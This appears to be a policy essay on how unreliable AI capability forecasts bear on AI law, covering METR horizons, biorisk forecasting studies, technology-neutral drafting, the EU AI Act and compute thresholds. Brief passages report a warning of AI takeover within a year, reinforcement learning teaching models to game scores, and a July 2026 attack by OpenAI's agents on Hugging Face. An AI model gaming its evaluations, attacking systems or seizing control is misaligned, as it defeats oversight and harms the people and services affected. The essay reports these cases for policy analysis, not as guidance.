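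The resulting uncertainty is large. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. A legislator therefore could not tell from this measurement whether AI was on the predicted schedule or a year ahead of it.

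METR published an update in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for regulators, who most need accurate measurements when capabilities are changing fast.

### When milestones arrive

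Forecasts of dates have a poor record, with some too early and others too late. In January 2026, Cotra, a specialist with good access to the data, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, so she had already allowed for some acceleration. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative, although that estimate was very uncertain and the forecast had not yet failed.

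The scenario *AI 2027* seems to have erred in the other direction, but its fastest curve for the 80% horizon was off by months rather than years. That curve showed four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out when GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 25 minutes. On Naam's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached four hours in early 2026. Another commenter noted that the scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

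*AI 2027* now looks too fast by some measures and too slow by others. Naam calculates that it overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, though he acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks real progress is several months ahead of the scenario. He relies on a METR investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

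That result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Longer-range forecasts differ more. After the METR investigation, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its expected dates earlier. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees with AI Futures and thinks a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research is slightly less likely than not to appear in 2027.

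A larger panel was much less alarmed a few months earlier. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting. The median expert saw a 0.08% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid.

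The two sets of forecasts are hard to compare because they answer different questions. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and the institute's rapid scenario requires AI to match or surpass the best humans at physical as well as cognitive tasks. Someone could expect automated AI research in 2027 and still doubt that robots will be that capable by 2030. Averaging the forecasts would therefore mislead a legislator. More usefully, thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, and equally bad if it fails when they do.

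### A study of AI and epidemic risk

The most relevant forecasts for rules on biological risk come from a 2025 study by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters made forecasts about large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

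The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates assuming that AI had acquired various abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Another was enabling half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

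| Situation | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards combined restrictions on models with a legal duty on makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Developers would have to keep model weights private and protect against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The experts thought that together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. That estimate does not apply to the 1.5% risk associated with the virology test.

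In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median participant expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. According to the study, AI had probably also passed a second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

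The participants were right that language models could reach this level, but wrong about the date by more than five years. This is some evidence that people can predict whether a capability is possible better than when it will arrive. But forecasts that a capability is possible are also easier to get right, because a single success confirms them, and until then the forecaster can always say that the capability will come later.

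A separate report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered a scenario in which AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also performs strongly in a study of the practical steps of an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. This sixfold increase is close to the fivefold one in the institute's study, but both figures rest largely on expert judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

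### Which capabilities come first

Predictions about the order in which capabilities arrive have been more accurate when people understand how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. Coding and mathematics should therefore advance before tasks that require judgement, and METR found this pattern in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised.

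The same reasoning is little help in predicting finer differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% of those that involved launching it. Both are routine parts of the same job, so a regulator could easily have assumed that an agent able to do one could do the other.

In biology, experts seem to have misjudged how closely LLMs' practical help would follow their success on written tests. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had LLMs from mid-2025.

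| | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that general forecasting skill is more useful than specialist knowledge.

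The two studies show AI passing a written virology test years before most experts expected, and then giving novices less practical help than a different group of forecasters expected. A legislator could have underestimated the danger by relying on the first prediction, or overestimated it by relying on the second. A rule that treats a high test score as proof of practical danger assumes there is little gap between the two, and that gap may close as models improve.

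### Conditional forecasts and the problem of scoring harm

The errors about dates are a good reason to avoid rules that work only if a capability arrives in a particular year. Conditional forecasts look more promising because they estimate what would follow if a capability appeared, without predicting when. The epidemic study offers a rare chance to examine one, since its condition came true. The median expert had put the 2028 risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. But Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters months after o3 had matched them, and the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline.

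The comparison is imperfect because the forecasters were different people, some may not have known about o3's result, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Another explanation is that the first group took success on the test as a sign of wider abilities, such as guiding a beginner through an experiment, which the models turned out to lack. If so, the group was forecasting the risk in a world where AI had improved in many ways, and the test result alone was much weaker evidence of the risk. Legislators who use a conditional forecast should therefore ask why the condition would raise the risk.

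The direction of a change is easier to forecast than its size, and people with opposing views sometimes agree on it. In the institute's 2026 survey, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster AI progress would raise the risk of catastrophe because society would have less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress to 2030 and 10% after rapid progress. Knowing the direction may be enough for a legislator deciding whether to prepare more or less. But forecasts of direction can also be wrong, as were those of the forecasters who expected LLMs to help novices in the laboratory trial.

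Nobody has been able to score the most important forecasts, those of catastrophic harm. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of ten years passing without one is 97% on the first estimate and 86% on the second, so ten such years would only slightly favour the first. Tripling the odds in favour of the lower estimate would take about 90 years without an epidemic, and by then the tools, the safeguards and the experts would all have changed.

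Some forecasts of lesser harms are easier to check. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the institute's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure for 2026 will help test these estimates, but the scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so nobody will know for years which estimate should have applied.

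Whether a forecast is scored as correct can also depend on how the question was worded. The institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, and the question covered only initial releases.

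Legislators can get more from forecasters by asking about the steps that lead to harm, which researchers can test within months or years. After learning the laboratory trial's result, most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their expectations for future trials. At the median, they now predict that 7% of novices with access to LLMs would complete the tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. If 25% completed them in a repeat, compared with 5% of novices with only the internet, the forecasters would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. New trials could test the 7% and 11% predictions, but they could not show whether 0.7% was the right estimate of the risk.

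## Technology-neutral law

Because AI forecasts are unreliable, legislators often try to write laws that will still make sense after the technology changes. They usually do this through technology neutrality, which means regulating effects and uses rather than technical means. For example, a law against intercepting private messages can cover letters, telephone calls and email if it does not specify how the messages travel.

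Technology neutrality is a popular but vague principle. Reed (2007) observes in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that its supporters use the term in several different senses. In *Technological Neutrality*, Craig quotes Reed's complaint that legislators agreed on the principle in an "almost complete absence of any clear understanding" of what it meant.

### Three meanings of neutrality

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, sorted these senses into three groups for information and communication technology, as Craig explains. Some people mean that the law should regulate the effects of what people do, whatever tools they use, so that conduct illegal offline is also illegal online. Others mean that the law should not favour one technology over another or hold back new ones. Still others mean that laws should be drafted in wording that will last and that ordinary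 people can understand.

A rule can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. Some governments decided not to apply broadcasting content rules to the internet. This treated the two technologies differently, but Craig counts it as a form of neutrality because uniform rules might have held back the internet.

The European Union's telecommunications framework of 2002 made technology neutrality a guiding principle. Before then, telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own rules. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) reports that the new framework had regulators apply the same competition test to all of them. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) take the principle to mean that the market, rather than the state, should decide which technologies succeed. In the 1990s, by contrast, European governments imposed a single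 standard, GSM, for mobile telephones.

The framework was neutral in how regulators should reach decisions, but applying the same test led to different duties because the markets differed. Regulators mostly left retail mobile services alone but placed heavy burdens on the dominant fixed-line companies, and could make them share their copper lines without imposing the same duty on other networks.

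### A neutral rule can still contain a forecast

The American Copyright Act of 1976 protects works recorded in any medium "now known or later developed". Congress therefore didn't have to guess how people would copy books and music in future. But it assumed that applying copyright to machines not yet invented would do more good than harm.

Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* argues that neutrality is often self-defeating. Linford's reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016), summarises the four problems Greenberg identifies. The first is that Congress cannot know whether applying an old rule to an unknown technology will serve the rule's purpose. Even people with a large stake in an existing technology can misjudge it, as the film industry did when it opposed Sony's Betamax video recorder and then came to rely on sales of recorded cassettes.

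Greenberg's other three problems concern how courts apply neutral laws. Broad wording leaves more cases where it is unclear whether the law applies, and Congress may put off updating a law it believes is future proof. Judges also differ over what makes two technologies alike. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different legal grounds for liability, partly because the systems' designs differed. Finally, extending old rules to new businesses may protect the established companies whose products those rules were written for.

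Greenberg wants Congress to write laws for known kinds of technology and leave courts and agencies to decide how those laws apply to new ones. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's criticism of technology-neutral law but doubts this remedy, because a list of narrow categories would create many uncertain boundaries instead of one. Linford's objection seems right for AI as well. A law listing "chatbots", "image generators" and "biological design tools" would soon lead to court disputes over how to classify a system that does all three jobs.

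Greenberg's first problem would remain even if courts applied a neutral law perfectly. Suppose a law required any supplier of laboratory guidance, whether a consultant, a publisher or an AI company, to vet its customers if the guidance would raise a novice's chance of making a listed virus by more than ten percentage points. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with language models from mid-2025 did no better than novices without them, so the law would not have covered those models. Suppliers would still have to pay for testing, so whether the law is worth passing depends on whether later tools will exceed that threshold.

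The figure of ten points also depends on a prediction of how many people would try to make such a virus. If ten people a year tried, raising their chance of success by ten percentage points would mean one more success a year on average, and if a thousand tried, it would mean a hundred more. A legislator who expected a thousand attempts would want a much lower figure.

### How the EU AI Act came to regulate models

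The European Union's AI Act is the main test of whether technology neutrality makes AI law last. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI according to their risk, regardless of the technique the developer had used. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives the examples of a system for screening job applicants, which would face strict duties, and a spam filter, which would not.

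General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single use. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have had to meet the duties for hiring tools. The model's developer might have had no duties, although only the developer could test the model before release or change how it was trained.

People noticed this gap well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology and Uuk's employer, was among the groups that raised it in a public consultation in August 2021. Three months later, Slovenia, then chair of the Council of member states' governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France took up the idea when it chaired the Council in 2022, and by the end of that year the governments had agreed on some duties for providers of general-purpose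 systems. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, the European Parliament proposed a full set of tiered duties for models.

France, Germany and Italy then objected that a two-tier system for models would breach technology neutrality, because the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Industry groups made the same complaint. Neutrality is a convenient argument for anyone who wants fewer rules for models, and France had pressed for separate treatment a year earlier, which suggests that principle was not its only concern.

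Negotiators agreed on a tiered system for the EU's AI Act in December 2023. All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document the model and give information to the companies that build on it, although most models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these last two duties. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses this risk.

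The three governments were right that these rules are not neutral, since they single out one kind of AI and treat its largest examples more strictly. But without them the Act would have been out of date before it came into force. Departing from neutrality made the Act cover more systems, and so probably lengthened its useful life.

The Act's neutral definition of an AI system also helped. Industry and some governments wanted a narrower definition based on machine learning, so that companies would know whether the law applied to them. The final text covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, so it already applied to AI agents when companies began to sell them. How long a law lasts seems to depend less on whether a provision is neutral than on whether it lets the law cover new systems that pose the risks the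 law was written for.

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He thinks no legislator can write future-proof rules for AI, because new capabilities emerge that nobody could have deduced from earlier systems, and he offers the late addition of the model rules as proof. The example is weak because the need for model rules was predictable; groups had pointed out the gap fifteen months before ChatGPT. Legislators lacked a reason to treat the warning as urgent.

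Schrepel scored eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria for how well they could adapt. He found that they provide for reviews and monitoring but seldom oblige anyone to act on the results, so a law can go unrevised despite these provisions. Six of the eight also use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make a required review optional.

The AI Act also benefited from its slow passage. If the EU had adopted the Commission's proposal within eighteen months, the Act would have passed by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and probably with weak rules for general-purpose models or none. The negotiators included these models because they were still drafting when the evidence arrived. This supports revising laws often, but it is little evidence of how well anyone can draft for the future. The rules' inclusion and survival also do not show that they work, and the Commission's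 powers to enforce them date only from August 2026.

### Regulating only uses and harms

Some supporters of neutrality oppose any regulation of AI as such and think the EU should never have written an AI law. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that technologies change quickly while human interests do not. It says the law should punish bad outcomes "no matter the means", as it already punishes killing whether the killer uses a hammer or a car. If AI leads to discrimination, legislators should strengthen discrimination law.

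Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Brian Williamson makes a similar argument. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he argues, a country may need a surveillance law but not an AI law. He draws on the history of steam power. Governments regulated railway safety rather than steam engines in general, and those rules remained relevant when trains switched to diesel and electricity. He adds that a law that burdens only AI can make people less safe by discouraging them from replacing a worse human procedure. For instance, a rule that only authorised people may prescribe medicines would exclude an automated system even if it made fewer mistakes.

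General law already regulates AI to some extent without relying on forecasts of its capabilities, and Dickinson would leave most AI regulation to it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that the best policy comes from experience, and that regulating early cuts the learning short. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* makes the more limited point that tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation, will largely govern the most advanced AI as long as little regulation applies before harm occurs.

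Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) take a more moderate position in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They want new rules but think general-purpose models are poor targets for them. The uses of such a model have so little in common that a rule for the model itself can refer only to technical properties like its size, which predict harm poorly. Such rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The EU's negotiators started from the same fact, that a general-purpose model fits no single use, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

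The right conclusion depends largely on whom a government can influence. When an employer uses AI to reject job applicants unfairly, a rule on hiring is enough, because regulators can identify the employer, who will still be in business and has reason to fear a fine. A terrorist who uses AI to try to start an epidemic is already committing a serious crime, so another law against that use would add very little. The law can still influence people earlier in the chain, such as the model's developer and the companies that sell laboratory supplies. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend that regulators look at the whole chain of events leading to a harm.

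Lawsuits would also give developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a tool with a 0.1% chance of helping an attacker cause an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $10 million, or 1% of the expected damage. Victims would also have to prove that the epidemic would not have happened without the tool, which could be impossible if the attacker had used many sources.

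Courts and legislators cannot learn much from experience if the first harm they see is a pandemic. Engineers and governments learned a great deal from railway accidents because the accidents were frequent and each did limited damage. The law only punishes the misuse of hammers, but for cars it also requires drivers to pass a test and manufacturers to fit brakes, because too many people would die if these rules came only after accidents.

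This reply counts against waiting for harm, but not against neutrality. A government can require a licence for anyone who sells explosives without naming a chemical formula, and it could regulate the supply of dangerous biological capabilities in advance without mentioning AI. However, such rules are harder to apply when officials cannot observe the result they care about. Maxwell and Bourreau note that standards which specify only a result may be unsuitable where compliance is difficult to verify and the danger is great, as with nuclear power stations. Dangerous AI tools seem to share both features. In such cases, regulators may do better to prescribe particular safeguards, even though these could become outdated.

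The uses-only position is strongest for harms that are common, visible and possible to compensate, where it needs hardly any forecasting. As a complete AI policy, however, it depends on the assumption that the technology will cause few harms of other kinds.

### Two laws that named a technology

Laws that name a technology often become outdated. The Audio Home Recording Act, the 1992 home-taping law that Winter and Bullock cite, is a well-known American example. Congress passed it after digital audiotape let people copy music at home without losing quality. The Act required manufacturers of digital recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies and to pay a levy to the music industry. In exchange, record companies could not sue consumers for certain private copying.

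The Act applied only to machines whose main purpose was to record music. It did not cover personal computers, which people were using within a few years to copy music in the MP3 format. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable MP3 player, and the record industry sued (Brauner 1999, *High-Tech Boxing Match*). An appeals court decided in 1999 that the Act did not cover the Rio, in part because the player copied its music from a computer's hard drive. Picker (2013), in *Copyright and Technology*, suggests that the Act may have killed digital audiotape. If so, it did the most damage to the technology it named and had little effect on MP3 copying, which mattered more.

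Neutral drafting might not have done better. If Congress had covered every device that can copy digital music, the Act would have applied to the personal computer and later the smartphone. Manufacturers would have had to build copying controls into all of them and pay a levy on machines that many people bought for other reasons. The law would have lasted longer, but its mistakes would have done far more harm. Congress's underlying error was expecting people to keep copying music on special-purpose machines, and better wording alone would not have corrected it.

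Congress could also have written a rule about conduct rather than devices, for example that anyone may copy music privately if they do not sell the copies. This would probably have aged better than the rules on recorders. But in 1992, people would have understood such a rule to mean that someone could make a tape for a friend. Once file-sharing let people supply strangers all over the world without selling anything, the same wording would have had a completely different effect.

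Rules on genetically modified crops were weak in a different way, because developers could avoid them by changing their methods. For decades the United States Department of Agriculture decided whether to review an engineered plant mainly by asking if its developer had used a plant pest, such as a bacterium used to carry new genes into plant cells. A developer could instead fire the genes into the cells with a "gene gun". In 2011 the department told Scotts Miracle-Gro that it had no authority under these rules over a herbicide-resistant grass made this way, although the same grass made with the bacterium would have needed a review.

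European rules produced the opposite error. They apply to genetically modified organisms but exempt plants bred by older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover plants made with newer, more precise editing methods. A breeder who made one deliberate change to a plant's DNA could therefore face strict rules that did not apply to a breeder who caused many random changes.

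Technology-neutral drafting would have worked better here. Canada reviews plants with novel traits whatever method produced them, so a developer cannot avoid review by changing the method. This suits crops because the main concerns, such as whether a plant will spread as a weed, depend on the plant's traits rather than the laboratory technique. Officials still have to decide which traits count as novel and how much evidence to require.

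The two cases suggest that technology-neutral law works well when the harm stays much the same as the means change, as with a herbicide-resistant weed. It works less well when new means alter the scale of the harm or how hard it is to prevent, as computers did with copying. If a law defined biological design tools by their training data or architecture, developers could avoid it by building the same capability another way, as happened with the gene gun. But a law covering every system with that capability might one day apply to most general-purpose models, and its drafters would have to decide now whether they would want that.

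### How strict to be, and when

A neutral definition lets a law cover new technologies without an amendment, which is useful where amendments take years, but it also makes the law less certain. Koops concludes that laws should be abstract enough to last but not so abstract that people cannot tell what they require. AEI complains that Colorado's AI law, whose definition resembles the EU's, is so broad that it would be hard to exclude an ordinary light switch. That is an exaggeration, since a switch does not really "infer" anything, but an official could reasonably be unsure whether the definition covers a spreadsheet that scores loan applications.

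Koops proposes writing the law at several levels, with general duties in the statute and concrete rules beneath it that officials evaluate periodically. The AI Act does much the same for general-purpose models. It states their providers' duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The EU published the code in July 2025 and can update it without amending the Act. This approach puts the detailed predictions in the rules that are easiest to change, though critics object that it moves political choices away from elected legislators.

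Someone still has to decide when the duties in a technology-neutral law begin. Maxwell and Bourreau warn that neutral laws can tempt regulators to move into new markets before there is evidence of a lasting problem. The neutral wording of the EU's telecommunications framework gave regulators authority over new networks, so legislators also had to judge how soon regulators should use it. They included a statement that regulators should not impose advance rules on emerging markets.

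In fast-moving internet markets, Maxwell and Bourreau would lean towards doing nothing, because competition often corrects problems that regulators miss, while a mistaken rule can suppress a useful business. That presumption is sensible for a dominant search engine but much harder to defend for a tool that might help someone cause an epidemic, since competitors will not correct the mistake of leaving it unregulated. Legislators could use equally neutral wording in both cases, but they would still need to estimate the danger to decide how strict the rule should be and how long it could wait.

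## Thresholds of compute, cost and revenue

Most laws on frontier models use a numerical threshold to decide which developers owe the strictest duties. A company that trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute, or earns more than a certain sum, has to publish safety plans, test its models or report incidents. These thresholds are useful because a developer can work out its training compute before there is a model to test, and because lawyers are unlikely to argue over whether one number is larger than another.

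What worries legislators, though, is what a model can do. They use compute as a substitute because more capable models have usually taken more of it to train, so a cutoff in a statute assumes that this relationship will last as long as the statute does. Suppose the least compute that can produce a dangerous model is C today, and better methods divide it by g every year. A cutoff of T then catches every dangerous model only for a limited time:

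years until the cutoff can miss a dangerous model = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(g)

If C is 10²⁶ FLOP and T is 10²⁵, the cutoff lasts about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and one year if it falls tenfold. Nobody has measured C, and the rate of decline, g, depends on research not yet done, so a legislator who picks T is forecasting both. A very low T would keep the cutoff working longer, but the law would then cover more and more harmless models as chips got cheaper.

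### The cutoffs

A think-tank essay, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, compares the laws with compute cutoffs in the EU and three American states. The table adds a federal order and a Californian bill that are no longer active but influenced the later laws.

| Measure | Compute cutoff | Money cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
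| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California |
| US executive order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million training cost |

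A developer can rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the cutoff as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's law has neither provision, so it doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however capable the model is.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes two layers of duties for AI developers in California. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

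California's revenue threshold was based more on political bargaining than on any estimate of danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a cutoff of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to satisfy opponents of the bill. New York's law originally set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model. In March 2026, the state's legislature replaced both provisions with California's wording.

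The figure of 10²⁶ comes from executive order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report on models above this cutoff, which no model on the market had yet passed. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that the definitions have no strong technical basis. The criticism is fair, although officials who wanted to regulate future models had little choice but to set the cutoff above existing models.

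The order set a much lower cutoff for biological models because a specialised model may need far less compute to become dangerous. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter, or weight, for each unit of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 22 times the order's biological cutoff but less than a quarter of the EU's general one. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 a month after Trump revoked the order. California's law would probably not cover such a model at any size, since it applies only to models that developers train on broad data and design for general use.

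### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The cost cutoff was meant to spare start-ups and universities, on the assumption that anyone able to build a dangerous model would have to spend that much. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later, however, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute cutoff.

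Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it reported to be comparable with leading American models. DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, or one-eighteenth of the bill's cutoff. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the same rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's cutoff.

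The $5.6 million covers less than many people assumed. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments, and the figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the company's chips. So a newcomer could not have hired a team, bought the equipment and produced V3 for $5.6 million.

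Adding those costs would not have made SB 1047 apply to V3, however, because the bill also counted only the compute used to train a model, at the market price of cloud computing. Legislators had chosen a cost that developers could calculate easily, but that could fall quickly while building an AI company remained expensive.

V3's release undermines the assumption that a company had to spend $100 million on one training run to stay near the frontier. It does not show that SB 1047 would have missed a catastrophe, because V3 was not the kind of model the bill's supporters feared most.

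The bill's inflation adjustment would have made this problem slightly worse. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation every year from 2026, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. But training a model to a given level of ability has been getting cheaper, so the cutoff would have had to fall to keep covering models with the same abilities.

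### When capability grows faster than compute

Like DeepSeek, the leading American companies have found ways to improve models without much more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict text. If Epoch AI is right about the compute, a threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, although OpenAI rated GPT-5's biological capability higher.

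According to Epoch AI, until recently developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than on post-training. At that ratio, a developer could do ten times as much post-training and raise total compute by only 9%. California's definition counts post-training, but that makes little difference if post-training can greatly improve a model's abilities while adding so little to the total.

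OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different number, pre-training loss, as a speed limit for the industry. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December 2026 by comparing models' losses with their scores on an index of general capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

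| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers held to such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in unintended ways. He works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the index is Anthropic's own version of one that Epoch AI maintains, but Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 supports the same conclusion.

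Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan made the same claim that day. Outsiders cannot easily check it because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. If it is true, a law that uses only the 10²⁶ cutoff leaves out many of the models it was written for.

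McCandlish went further and blamed the compute cutoff for leaving outside regulation a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The cutoff is at most part of the explanation, because California would probably not have received a mandatory report of the attack even if the agents' model had been far above it. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An incident can also count if it causes harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the deception of a developer counts in some circumstances.

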